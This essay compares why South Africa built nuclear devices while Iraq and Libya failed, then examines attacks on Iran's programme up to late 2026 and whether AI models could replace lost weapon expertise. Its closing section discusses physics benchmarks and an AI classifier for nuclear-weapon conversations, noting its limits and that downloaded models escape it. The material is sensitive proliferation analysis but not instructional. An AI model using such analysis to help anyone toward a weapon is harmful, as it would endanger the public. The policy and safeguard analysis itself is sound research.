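Libya and Iraq both spent heavily on nuclear programmes without getting a weapon. Iraq spent more than South Africa and employed thousands of scientists, but it had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. South Africa built six devices between 1979 and 1989 despite international sanctions. The three programmes overlapped in time, so later advances in technology cannot explain why only South Africa succeeded.

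| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $200 million | $1 billion to $10 billion | Unknown, but large |
| Staff | 230 to 300 at the end, without enrichment | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | Too few, many of them foreign |
| Fissile material | Enough for six devices | No highly enriched uranium of its own making | None |
| Outside help | Early training abroad, later secret imports | French reactor, Italian laboratories, German centrifuge designs | Soviet reactor, foreign staff, the Khan network |
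| Computing | Wrote its own design programs | No sign that it was an obstacle | No sign that it was an obstacle |
| Management | Divided, but able to finish the job | Rival agencies and little oversight | Hardly any working institutions |

Iraq probably spent more than South Africa even on the lowest estimate, though the cost figures are rough. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the total at less than 680 million rand over ten years. He converted this to dollars at the mid-1990s exchange rate, but the rand had been worth much more in the early 1980s, so the programme cost more than $200 million in dollars of the time. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2013) puts Iraq's spending at roughly $1 billion in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, a 1992 article in *Physics Today*, estimated the value of the equipment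 and staff at $5 billion to $10 billion.

The staff figures are harder to compare because the South African ones leave out the people who enriched the uranium. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) counted about 70 people in the early 1980s, 230 by 1989, and about 400 over the life of the programme. A 1994 account from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, gives 100 and 300 for the same dates. Only about 20 of the 100 built the devices, and most of the others worked in administration and security. The Iraqi figure of 7,000 scientists covers the whole programme, and exportcontrols.info suggests that there were only a few hundred key individuals. The two core groups may therefore have been much closer in size than the totals are.

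### South Africa's wait for uranium

South Africa mined a lot of uranium and at first wanted to enrich it to sell at a higher price. Its scientists began research in the 1960s and had enriched uranium in the laboratory by the end of 1967, using a process they developed themselves. South Africa began building a pilot plant in 1971. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978 but had not produced enough for one device until the second half of 1979.

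Work on the device started later than work on enrichment and finished sooner. In 1971 the minister of mines approved research on nuclear explosives, officially for mining and construction. According to J. W. de Villiers, who is thought to have led the work, only three engineers did the early research on the gun-type design and implosion theory. By mid-1977 the Atomic Energy Board, the corporation's predecessor, had a gun-type device that was complete except for the uranium. The device had taken about six years, whereas a 2005 American study, reproduced in Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), gives 18 years for the one country that succeeded with this type of enrichment.

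Material was therefore the limiting factor for the first South African device, and most of the money also seems to have gone to it. The weapons plant's annual budget rose from about 10 million rand in the early 1980s to between 20 and 25 million at the end, which implies operating costs of some 150 million rand over the decade. New buildings cost another 36 million. Together these are little more than a quarter of Stumpf's total, and uranium presumably accounts for most of the rest.

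Computing was not an obstacle for South Africa. A group at its Atomic Energy Board wrote its own programs to calculate how a device would behave. The designers did not trust the programs at first and thought they would need a full nuclear test to check them. As laboratory experiments agreed with the theory, the designers decided they could do without a test. They had also chosen the simplest design, which made a test less necessary, as it had for the Americans in 1945.

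Foreign help mattered mainly at the start. In the 1950s and 1960s South Africa sent staff to Europe and the United States for training, and the Americans supplied a research reactor. In 1976 A. J. Roux, the founder of the nuclear programme, credited American training and assistance with much of the country's progress. He had reason to flatter Washington, which was cutting off the reactor's fuel at the time. But the programme later had to solve most of its problems alone, and for that it clearly needed people who already knew the field.

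### Six devices, most of them late

After 1979 the delay came from building the weapon rather than producing the uranium. The government assigned the deliverable bombs to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, which opened a factory for them in 1981. Stumpf says Armscor then built them at an orderly pace of less than one a year, in step with the supply of uranium. Kelley (2020) disagrees in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. He found that a serious safety defect left the armed forces without a usable weapon from 1982 to 1988, and that Armscor completed most of the weapons in 1988 and 1989, although the supply of uranium was growing.

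Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only member of the IAEA's 1993 visiting team cleared to examine the designs. The agency later lost most of its records of the visits, so much of his account depends on his memory. But the Institute for Science and International Security also reports that the first weapon to meet Armscor's own requirements was not ready until August 1987, so Stumpf's version probably oversimplifies what happened.

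Kelley attributes the delay to how the programme was organised. The Atomic Energy Board's scientists understood physics but not military needs, while Armscor's engineers understood manufacturing, safety and reliability but not physics. The original scientists had no part in the work at the new factory, and many lost interest and left. The armed forces never specified how powerful the bombs should be, and Kelley suspects that they regarded the project as an expensive nuisance. Secrecy slowed the work further, because Armscor had to make many parts that it might otherwise have ordered.

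South Africa was therefore not a model of good management, but it set itself a modest technical goal and kept working towards it. Its engineers could recognise a fault, redesign the part and test it again. Kelley, who inspected both programmes, judges that South Africa achieved "far more with its meagre resources" than Iraq did with its oil income.

### Iraq's scientists and their promises

Iraq first tried to obtain plutonium. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) describes how France supplied the Osirak reactor and Italy added laboratories and a fuel plant at the same site. After Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, Iraq failed to replace it and turned to uranium. It put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation but also explored gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and centrifuges. By 1991 it had made only tiny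 quantities of enriched uranium.

Iraq's choice of the electromagnetic method was questionable. The study that Sagan reproduces lists 11 countries that had shown interest in the method and only one that had produced more than a few grams of material. But the method relied on old technology, so Iraq could get simple equipment for it despite export controls.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, draws on archives and fieldwork in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) to explain why the work went so slowly. She argues that dictators such as Saddam Hussein weaken state institutions so that nobody can challenge them, which leaves the state unable to plan a complicated technical project or check its progress. Saddam created competing agencies, and scientists spent whole days in meetings blaming one another for delays. He knew nothing about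 nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what suited them.

In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline. They reorganised the programme, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, though he never carried out the threat.

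The same scientists then began to make some progress under new management, which suggests that management had been a large part of the problem. However, Kamil also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, which could explain the improvement as much as the reorganisation does.

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait and started a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors, which was under IAEA safeguards. That autumn Kamil wrongly told Saddam that they were on the threshold of a weapon. Iraq already had the uranium, but according to Hymans the programme made almost no progress because of technical problems. This suggests that fissile material was not Iraq's only obstacle, although building a bomb in a few months of wartime would have been very difficult anyway.

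### Libya's unopened boxes

Libya's difficulties were more basic. Its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without success. The country educated too few scientists and engineers, so it hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian. Some of the Egyptians went on strike during a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Libyan scientists often failed to come to work, and the regime could hardly dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them.

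The same shortage of people left Libya's equipment broken or unused. Nobody knew how to repair the machines that broke, and technicians kept others in their boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin them. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor because the staff could not filter the cooling water. Libya's purchases from the Khan network did nothing to solve these problems.

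Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of Braut-Hegghammer's research, describes the damage from this attempt at a "stateless state" as particularly severe. Saddam had only fragmented his state, and Iraq still had universities, engineers and factories that a determined manager could put to work. Libya also may not have wanted a bomb strongly. Montgomery points out that it may have kept the programme partly as a bargaining chip. Because a half-hearted effort can look much like an incompetent one from outside, Libya is weaker evidence than Iraq about the role of institutions.

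### Too much interference or too little oversight

Hymans also blames management, but for nearly the opposite reason. He argues that nuclear programmes work best when scientists and engineers control their own work, because technical decisions then rest on expert judgement. In what he calls neopatrimonial states, officials depend on the ruler's personal favour, and no strong institutions stop the ruler from meddling. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he interferes, and the more he promotes flatterers over competent people. Hymans writes that the Iraqi leadership's distrustful and domineering actions gradually destroyed the enthusiasm the scientists had felt after the bombing of Osirak.

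His strongest example is China, where Mao Zedong's style of rule should have ruined the programme. General Nie Rongzhen, who led it, protected his experts from political demands. He liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." China tested its first bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target and two years before the Cultural Revolution, which sent many scientists to work on farms. The case supports the idea that protecting scientists can help, and it also shows that a country's general style of government is a poor guide to how it will run a particular programme.

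Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq is stronger than Hymans's because it explains why nobody corrected the programme's mistakes for so long. She found that scientists usually ran the Iraqi and Libyan programmes without interference from the ruler. They had much of the autonomy that Hymans recommends, and they used it to hide their failures. Saddam interfered in 1987, but only after years of failure. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a ruler who cannot get honest reports is likely either to leave a failing programme alone or to intervene without knowing what is wrong.

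South Africa does not fully fit either account. Its leaders left technical decisions to the experts, as Hymans would advise. This produced a working device, but years of delay followed because no one made the scientists, engineers and armed forces work together. A programme seems to need both freedom for its specialists and someone who can tell whether they are succeeding.

The expertise Iraq lacked was therefore mainly organisational. It had plenty of trained scientists, but it could not get them to settle on priorities, report problems and combine their work. It also lacked some individual skills, particularly in making precise parts, and foreign suppliers could provide only some of these. Libya lacked both individual skills and organisation. South Africa had enough of both to build a simple weapon, and its delays came from poor organisation after its scientists had solved the basic problems.

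### Bombing, sanctions and war

Neither management theory fully accounts for outside action against these programmes. Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor closed the plutonium route, and Grape and colleagues found that it strongly affected which material Iraq pursued. Hymans argues that the reactor had not been a real threat and that the attack provoked Iraq's secret weapons project. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the attack made Saddam more determined. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have had a bomb sooner without it, because nobody knows whether Saddam would have made an equally serious attempt to use the reactor for weapons.

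Sanctions had mixed effects on South Africa. They forced its engineers to find substitutes for equipment they could not buy, which must have slowed them. But Grape and colleagues conclude that the weapons were so primitive that South Africa could make most of the parts itself or import them despite the sanctions. Stumpf claims that the American refusal to deliver reactor fuel helped push the country towards a bomb and left Washington with little influence. But he was an official of the former programme and had an interest in blaming foreigners, and the work on explosives had begun five years before the fuel stopped. Diplomatic pressure did make South Africa abandon its test site in the Kalahari Desert in August 1977, after Soviet and American intelligence had discovered it. The cancelled test would have used no highly enriched uranium, so this did not delay the first device.

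The war was the decisive outside event for Iraq, because American-led air strikes and then inspectors destroyed or dismantled its plants. Analysts disagree about what would have happened otherwise. An IAEA report of 1997 concluded that Iraq might have had a first bomb from its own uranium by 1994 at the earliest. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have succeeded in the mid-1990s, and the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* projected a small arsenal by then. Hymans thinks even the IAEA's date overestimates Iraq's abilities. He adds that Saddam had probably lost faith in the project, since he invaded Kuwait without waiting for a bomb.

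Hymans is right that the invasion was connected to Saddam's way of ruling. But Iraq's programme was starting to improve when bombing and inspections ended it, so its failure is poor evidence that it could never have worked. Mismanagement explains why Iraq had no bomb after ten years of effort, but the war and the inspections are enough to explain why it had none after 15 or 20. Libya's programme, by contrast, had failed for decades before anyone intercepted its shipments.

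### Do other programmes show the same pattern?

Three cases can suggest a cause but are too few to show how common it is, so Hymans compared all 17 programmes in which he thinks the country's top leaders were clearly committed to building the bomb.

| Start of programme | Programmes | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

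Later programmes were slower even though technology had become easier to obtain. Lack of money does not seem to explain the slowdown, since the states that succeeded had an average income per person of $3,773 at the start of their programmes, against $5,520 for those that failed. Hymans doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause, because inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun well before then. He attributes the slowdown to a shift in nuclear programmes from developed to developing countries, most of which had weaker institutions.

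The difference in success rates is large, but the average of 17 years comes from only three programmes. South Africa, one of the three, took at most eight years from the approval of research in 1971 to the first loaded device in November 1979, so the other two must have averaged more than 20 years. The failures include programmes ended by war or foreign pressure as well as those that collapsed by themselves.

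Sagan raises two more problems for Hymans's argument. North Korea had the kind of personal rule that Hymans associates with failure, but it produced fissile material and tested a bomb under sanctions. Iraq, despite its corruption and fear, was found in 1991 to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought. Hymans claims only that such states usually take longer and fail more often. North Korea's success is consistent with this weaker claim, which is harder to disprove with a single case.

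Such counts also depend on when a programme is taken to have begun. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that seems to put the formal start of the weapons programme in 1973. President F. W. de Klerk, who ended the programme, said it began in 1974, while Stumpf says its purpose was peaceful until 1977. Measured to November 1979, South Africa took eight years from the start of research on explosives, but about two from when the purpose became openly military. Governments may also be undecided for years, so a programme may have no definite start date.

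In a 2007 study, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke scored countries' capacity to build nuclear weapons on seven indicators, including uranium, electricity supply and several kinds of specialist. They found that states with more of this capacity were more likely to start a weapons programme. Sagan shows that the indicators are crude. A country that had run a research reactor for three years was counted as having nuclear engineers, and one that assembled cars and made radios or televisions was counted as having specialists in explosives and electronics. In the data for 2001, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. South Africa scored below full capacity even though it had built six bombs and still had the uranium from them. The index did not include enrichment or reprocessing plants, or measure whether a state could organise its specialists.

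Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about the effect of foreign help. Matthew Kroenig counted at least 14 transfers of sensitive technology, such as enrichment plants and weapon designs, between 1958 and 2002, and argued that they helped the recipients get the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link between weapons programmes and the IAEA's technical aid for producing and handling nuclear fuel.

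These links do not prove that the help caused the programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian technology. In reply to Kroenig, Montgomery argues that sensitive transfers have had limited success and can set a programme back, as he says the Khan network's sales did. He also notes that non-military personal dictatorships seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other states but succeed less often.

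South Africa and Libya suggest how both sides could be partly right. South Africa sent people abroad for general training years before it decided to build a bomb, and they could apply that training to unforeseen problems. Libya bought finished equipment and drawings for a particular machine. An average across all recipients combines these two kinds of help, so it is a poor guide to what a given state would gain from either.

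## Iran: attacks on plants, material and scientists

When outside powers attacked Iran's nuclear programme in force, it was much further along than Iraq's had been. Iran had working enrichment plants, a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and scientists with decades of experience. Since about 2010 its opponents have attacked all of these, so Iran is the best test of what an outside power can destroy. But the evidence since June 2025 is poor because inspectors have not been able to visit the bombed sites.

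### The programme before June 2025

In the 1990s more than 200 Iranian experts helped draw up a plan for a nuclear industry, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, published in July 2025. Some of them later led the Amad Plan, a secret weapons programme of the early 2000s. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Israel and some outside experts contend that it secretly preserved important parts of the work. Iran denies ever having sought nuclear weapons.

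Iran continued its enrichment programme, which had begun with centrifuge designs from the Khan network. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) explains that this would be enough for 10 nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and in March 2025 US intelligence also judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon",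 as the Arms Control Association points out. American and Iranian negotiators had held five rounds of talks and were due to meet again on 15 June.

### Stuxnet and the killings of 2010 to 2020

The best-known early attack on the plants was Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz. In the 2026 essay *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Padovan attributes it to the United States and Israel and says it destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges in the early 2010s. Neither government has officially confirmed its role. Padovan does not estimate how much time Iran lost, and the number of centrifuges destroyed is not enough to work it out. Iran could already make its own centrifuges by then, and it had three enrichment plants operating in June 2025, so the delay was temporary.

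Padovan also reports that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, killed five Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. In November 2020 it killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence regarded as the architect of the weapons programme. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010 and ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization from 2011 to 2013.

The Institute for Science and International Security calls these killings disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term. Iran's enrichment grew afterwards, which is consistent with that assessment. But enrichment is a poor measure of what Iran lost with Fakhrizadeh, because he worked on weapons research and outsiders know little about how that progressed.

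In January 2018 Mossad agents took 110,000 documents on the weapons programme from a warehouse in Tehran. Other governments learned a great deal about the Amad Plan from the documents, but Iran may have lost very little information. The Institute believes that Israel destroyed another copy of the archive in June 2025, when it bombed the headquarters of SPND, the Iranian defence research organisation that employed many former Amad scientists. Padovan says only that the building may have held a copy.

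### The 12-day war

Israel's campaign of June 2025, which the United States soon joined, destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. According to RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, it also destroyed fuel production buildings at Isfahan, the main research centre, and hit a heavy water reactor at Arak that might have offered a plutonium route to a weapon.

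Nine scientists died in the first wave on 13 June, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. Counts for the whole war range from 14 to almost 20. The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 dead, of whom 11 were on a list published by the Israeli military. Eleven is the safer figure for the loss of weapons expertise, because the Institute found no evidence that the other eight had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan, though little is public about their careers. One of the eight was the wife of a scientist on the list, and another was an AI specialist who may have died because of an explosion in the building next door.

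Those 11 were senior, with an average age of 60. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan, at least six had been senior managers at SPND, and ten had held university posts. At least three were experts in the computer simulation of nuclear processes, so the killings affected Iran's ability to run such simulations as well as its ability to build a weapon.

Officials disagreed from the start about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's programme. Joshua Zarka, an Israeli ambassador, told the Associated Press that the killings alone had set Iran back by "quite a number of years", in an interview carried by the Millennium Post. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) contrasts Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated the programme with early assessments of a much shorter setback. The American figures below come from a Reuters report of 4 May 2026, which relied on anonymous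 sources and ran in the Miami Herald as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | A bomb within about three to six months |
| June 2025 | President Trump | Programme obliterated |
| June 2025 | Israeli ambassador | Several years' delay from the killings |
| Mid-2025 | Early intelligence assessments, head of the IAEA | Perhaps only months of delay |
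| After the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence | A bomb within about nine months to a year |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | No change |

According to American estimates, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to.

### Renewed war and missing uranium

In November 2025 Rafael Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not hit (IAEA, 2025). The board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium "without delay", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025), but Iran did not do so.

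The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. American forces concentrated on conventional military targets and Iran's leadership, while Israel also hit nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing facility in late March. The attackers also killed more scientists, including Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, according to the Michigan radio station WHMI. A truce began on 7 April. By early May, US intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Some analysts attributed this to a lack of major nuclear targets that the attackers could still destroy easily and safely.

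The fighting and the negotiations continued through the summer. On 13 June, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Iran had blocked access to its enriched uranium, which would make it harder to remove or destroy. Four days later, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (Associated Press, 2026) described a memorandum that called on Iran to at least dilute the material. American strikes were under way again in July, according to *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that the two governments were talking again.

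Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. In May 2026 the IAEA believed that about half the uranium enriched to 60 percent had been in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms, or 60 to 65 percent of the total, was at Isfahan, with up to 80 kilograms at the Fordow enrichment plant and the rest at Natanz. The article also says that the IAEA placed about 440 kilograms at Isfahan in February, but that figure is probably for the whole stockpile, not just the part stored there.

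Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the uranium "for a year and a half". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

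### Can bombing destroy knowledge?

European governments and many analysts hold that attacks cannot eliminate Iran's nuclear expertise, so any delay will be short. In June 2025 the British foreign secretary, David Lammy, told Parliament that strikes "cannot destroy the knowledge Iran has acquired over several decades". RUSI's *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025) made the same argument about killing scientists.

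Good evidence supports this view. Iran recovered from the earlier killings, and its expertise is spread across universities, military institutes and the Atomic Energy Organization. Abbasi-Davani said in April 2025, two months before Israel killed him, that nuclear research and teaching went on all over the country. When the leaders of the Amad Plan scaled it back in 2003, they discussed how to keep their staff and write down what they had done. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that able physicists could work out a basic design again even if Iran had lost all its records.

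An Iranian official made a weaker version of this argument, saying that "hundreds of nuclear scientists" could replace the dead. The number of scientists is a poor guide, because few of them will have worked on weapons. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the 11 had been professors, was more candid, saying that others could fill their places but that it would take time.

The Institute for Science and International Security takes the opposite view, that Iran will be slow to rebuild the experience it lost in the killings of 2025. It argues that only a few people in such a secret programme probably knew how all the parts were meant to work together. Many of the dead also had experience of managing weapons work, which is hard to acquire. Iraq's long failure to coordinate its scientists suggests that the loss of experienced managers could matter more than the number of dead.

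Israel also tried to keep others from taking their places. It bombed universities and weapons workshops, and warned scientists on social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Padovan reports that Iran moved the surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas and replaced those who taught. This protected them but must also have made it harder for them to train successors. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* adds that the dead included potential successors to Fakhrizadeh.

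This argument rests mostly on the dead scientists' careers, and nobody has published evidence that their deaths stopped a project. The Institute's figures can also support the other side, since professors with an average age of 60 had already had decades to train younger people. Both sides also had political reasons for their claims. Israel wanted to show that the killings had worked, and European governments wanted a negotiated settlement.

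David Albright, the Institute's president, came close to reconciling the two positions in May 2026 when he said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Explicit knowledge will almost certainly survive in Iran's documents and universities, while some tacit knowledge died with the people who had it. The remaining disagreement is about how long Iran would need to replace the lost knowledge. Padovan thinks the damage is measured in years, well short of the break across a generation that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind when they wrote of uninventing nuclear weapons.

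The killing of the scientists probably delayed a missile warhead, which Iran had not finished developing, more than it delayed a crude device, which depends less on experience. Reuters noted that the loss of the scientists may have set Iran back further than the American estimates suggest.

### Why the surviving uranium matters so much

Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium took years to produce, and bombing the plants did not undo that work. If Iran can still use the material, little enrichment work remains. If the material is lost or beyond reach, Iran would have to replace its plants and produce a new stock before it could build a weapon. Estimates of how long that would take could easily differ by years depending on which case analysts assume, even if they agreed about everything else.

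Destroying most of Iran's enriched uranium would not be enough to prevent a first bomb, since one weapon needs only a tenth of it. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said in May 2026 that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all of it, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. US officials had considered sending ground troops to retrieve it. Diluting the uranium, as the June memorandum required, would undo much of the enrichment work but leave the material in the country. Iran may find that easier to accept than sending its stock abroad, which RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that it refuses to do.

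The fate of the uranium also affects how much the killings could delay a bomb. If the uranium is usable, the remaining work is mostly weaponisation, and every month Iran spends replacing lost experience could delay the bomb by a month. If Iran has to start enriching again, new weapon scientists could learn their work while others rebuild the plants, and the killings might cause no extra delay.

The attacks may also affect whether Iran decides to build a bomb. The United States assessed in March 2025 that Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, had not ordered one. Iran has since been through two wars and is now led by his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei. Padovan argues that the attacks have given Iran stronger reasons to want a weapon. Israel's threats may discourage scientists from working on one but could also help persuade the government that it needs one.

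## AI models as a source of nuclear expertise

At least three of the weapon scientists Israel killed in June 2025 were experts in simulating nuclear processes, and Iran may need years to train others with similar experience. If an AI model could do their work, a state could pursue nuclear weapons even if it had lost its specialists or never had any. How much a model can help depends on the user's expertise, because a physicist can check an answer that a novice has to trust. Governments keep most of the direct evidence on nuclear weapons secret, and the public evidence comes mainly from tests of general physics and research on other kinds of weapon.

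### Calculating, and knowing what to calculate

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer. GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3. It could search the web and write its own programs but had no hints from people. Some of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions.

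Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, solved 46. Without web access, both models solved 46, which suggests that they have memorised much of the published literature. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences between models mean little. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, solved only 27 and 21, and gaps this large are more reliable.

None of the problems concerned weapons, but they required the ability to calculate correct numbers from physics that has already been written down, a skill that was once scarce in weapon programmes. Wartime Los Alamos and the early Soviet programme needed whole groups of people for this. A state can now buy much of the same skill for a few dollars a problem.

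The skill is less like choosing a design or deciding which physical effects a calculation can safely leave out. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after people have built a theory and found a useful question to ask of it. In their experience, AI agents are not good at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a simpler one that is just as interesting. They could not measure this, and accept that other researchers may have had different experiences. The hydrogen bomb programmes lost most of their time at this earlier stage, searching for a workable idea.

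GPT-6 Astra failed a problem that required working backwards from a curve to its equation, and no other model solved it either. One problem is weak evidence, especially since the solution depended partly on an unusual reading of the question. But weapon designers face a similar task whenever a test gives an odd result and they have to work out the cause.

Models also do much worse on questions that nobody has answered. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested several models on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 14 percent. This figure is rough because other AI models graded the answers without reference solutions. It is more impressive than it looks, though, because the researchers who posed the problems had not solved them. Chandra and colleagues list important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes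 problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

We therefore cannot rule out that a model could find an idea like the one Ulam and Teller had in 1951. Recognising that the idea is good might be harder than finding it. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but judging a weapon concept requires physical data, and a newcomer has little of that. Carayol's idea went unused in France for five months. A model that checks calculations reliably might have shortened that delay, since his managers lacked a trustworthy second opinion more than they lacked ideas.

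These tests measure explicit knowledge and the ability to reason with it, and none involved metal, explosives or plutonium. A model may be able to describe how a skilled machinist works, but describing the work is different from being able to do it, and the evidence that tacit knowledge matters was strongest in manufacturing.

### Secret tests and a public classifier

The most direct evidence comes from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks since April 2024. That November, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quoted Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, as saying there was "a national security imperative" to find out whether AI could produce dangerous nuclear or radiological information. The agency has not published its findings, so outsiders don't know whether Claude produced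 anything that worried its experts.

The tests led to a classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, though only some of its results are public. The classifier is a program meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, written so that the company could see it without access to classified material. Because the agency could not share classified material and the company could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

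These three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. Such conversations are rare in real use, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections. The test was too small to rule out such a rate. If there were 300 prompts, for example, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 45 percent chance of flagging none of those 80.

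Once Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. This is reasonable evidence that the classifier can recognise the subject of a conversation, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much Claude's answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

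Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that Anthropic's classifier protects anyone. In the institute's summary, *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, Khlaaf calls the company's promise "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to guard if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

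Khlaaf is right that the published figures do not show that Claude had anything dangerous to reveal. But Khlaaf assumes that the danger lies in secrets. The Nth Country Experiment relied on open literature, and the physics tests suggest that models have learned much of the published physics and can work out results not in it. A model could therefore help a weapon designer without having seen a classified document. The objection is stronger for hydrogen bombs and compact warheads, where much of what a newcomer lacks is secret test data.

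A state's own physicists would also need the information less than a novice would, and they could use a weaker model. Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback from a human researcher would substantially improve even the worst of the models they tested. A classifier inside Claude has no effect on a downloaded model running on a government's own computers. For now, such controls have some value because the leading models are more capable than the open ones, but that gap matters less to users who can correct a model's mistakes.

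### What the companies promise to watch for

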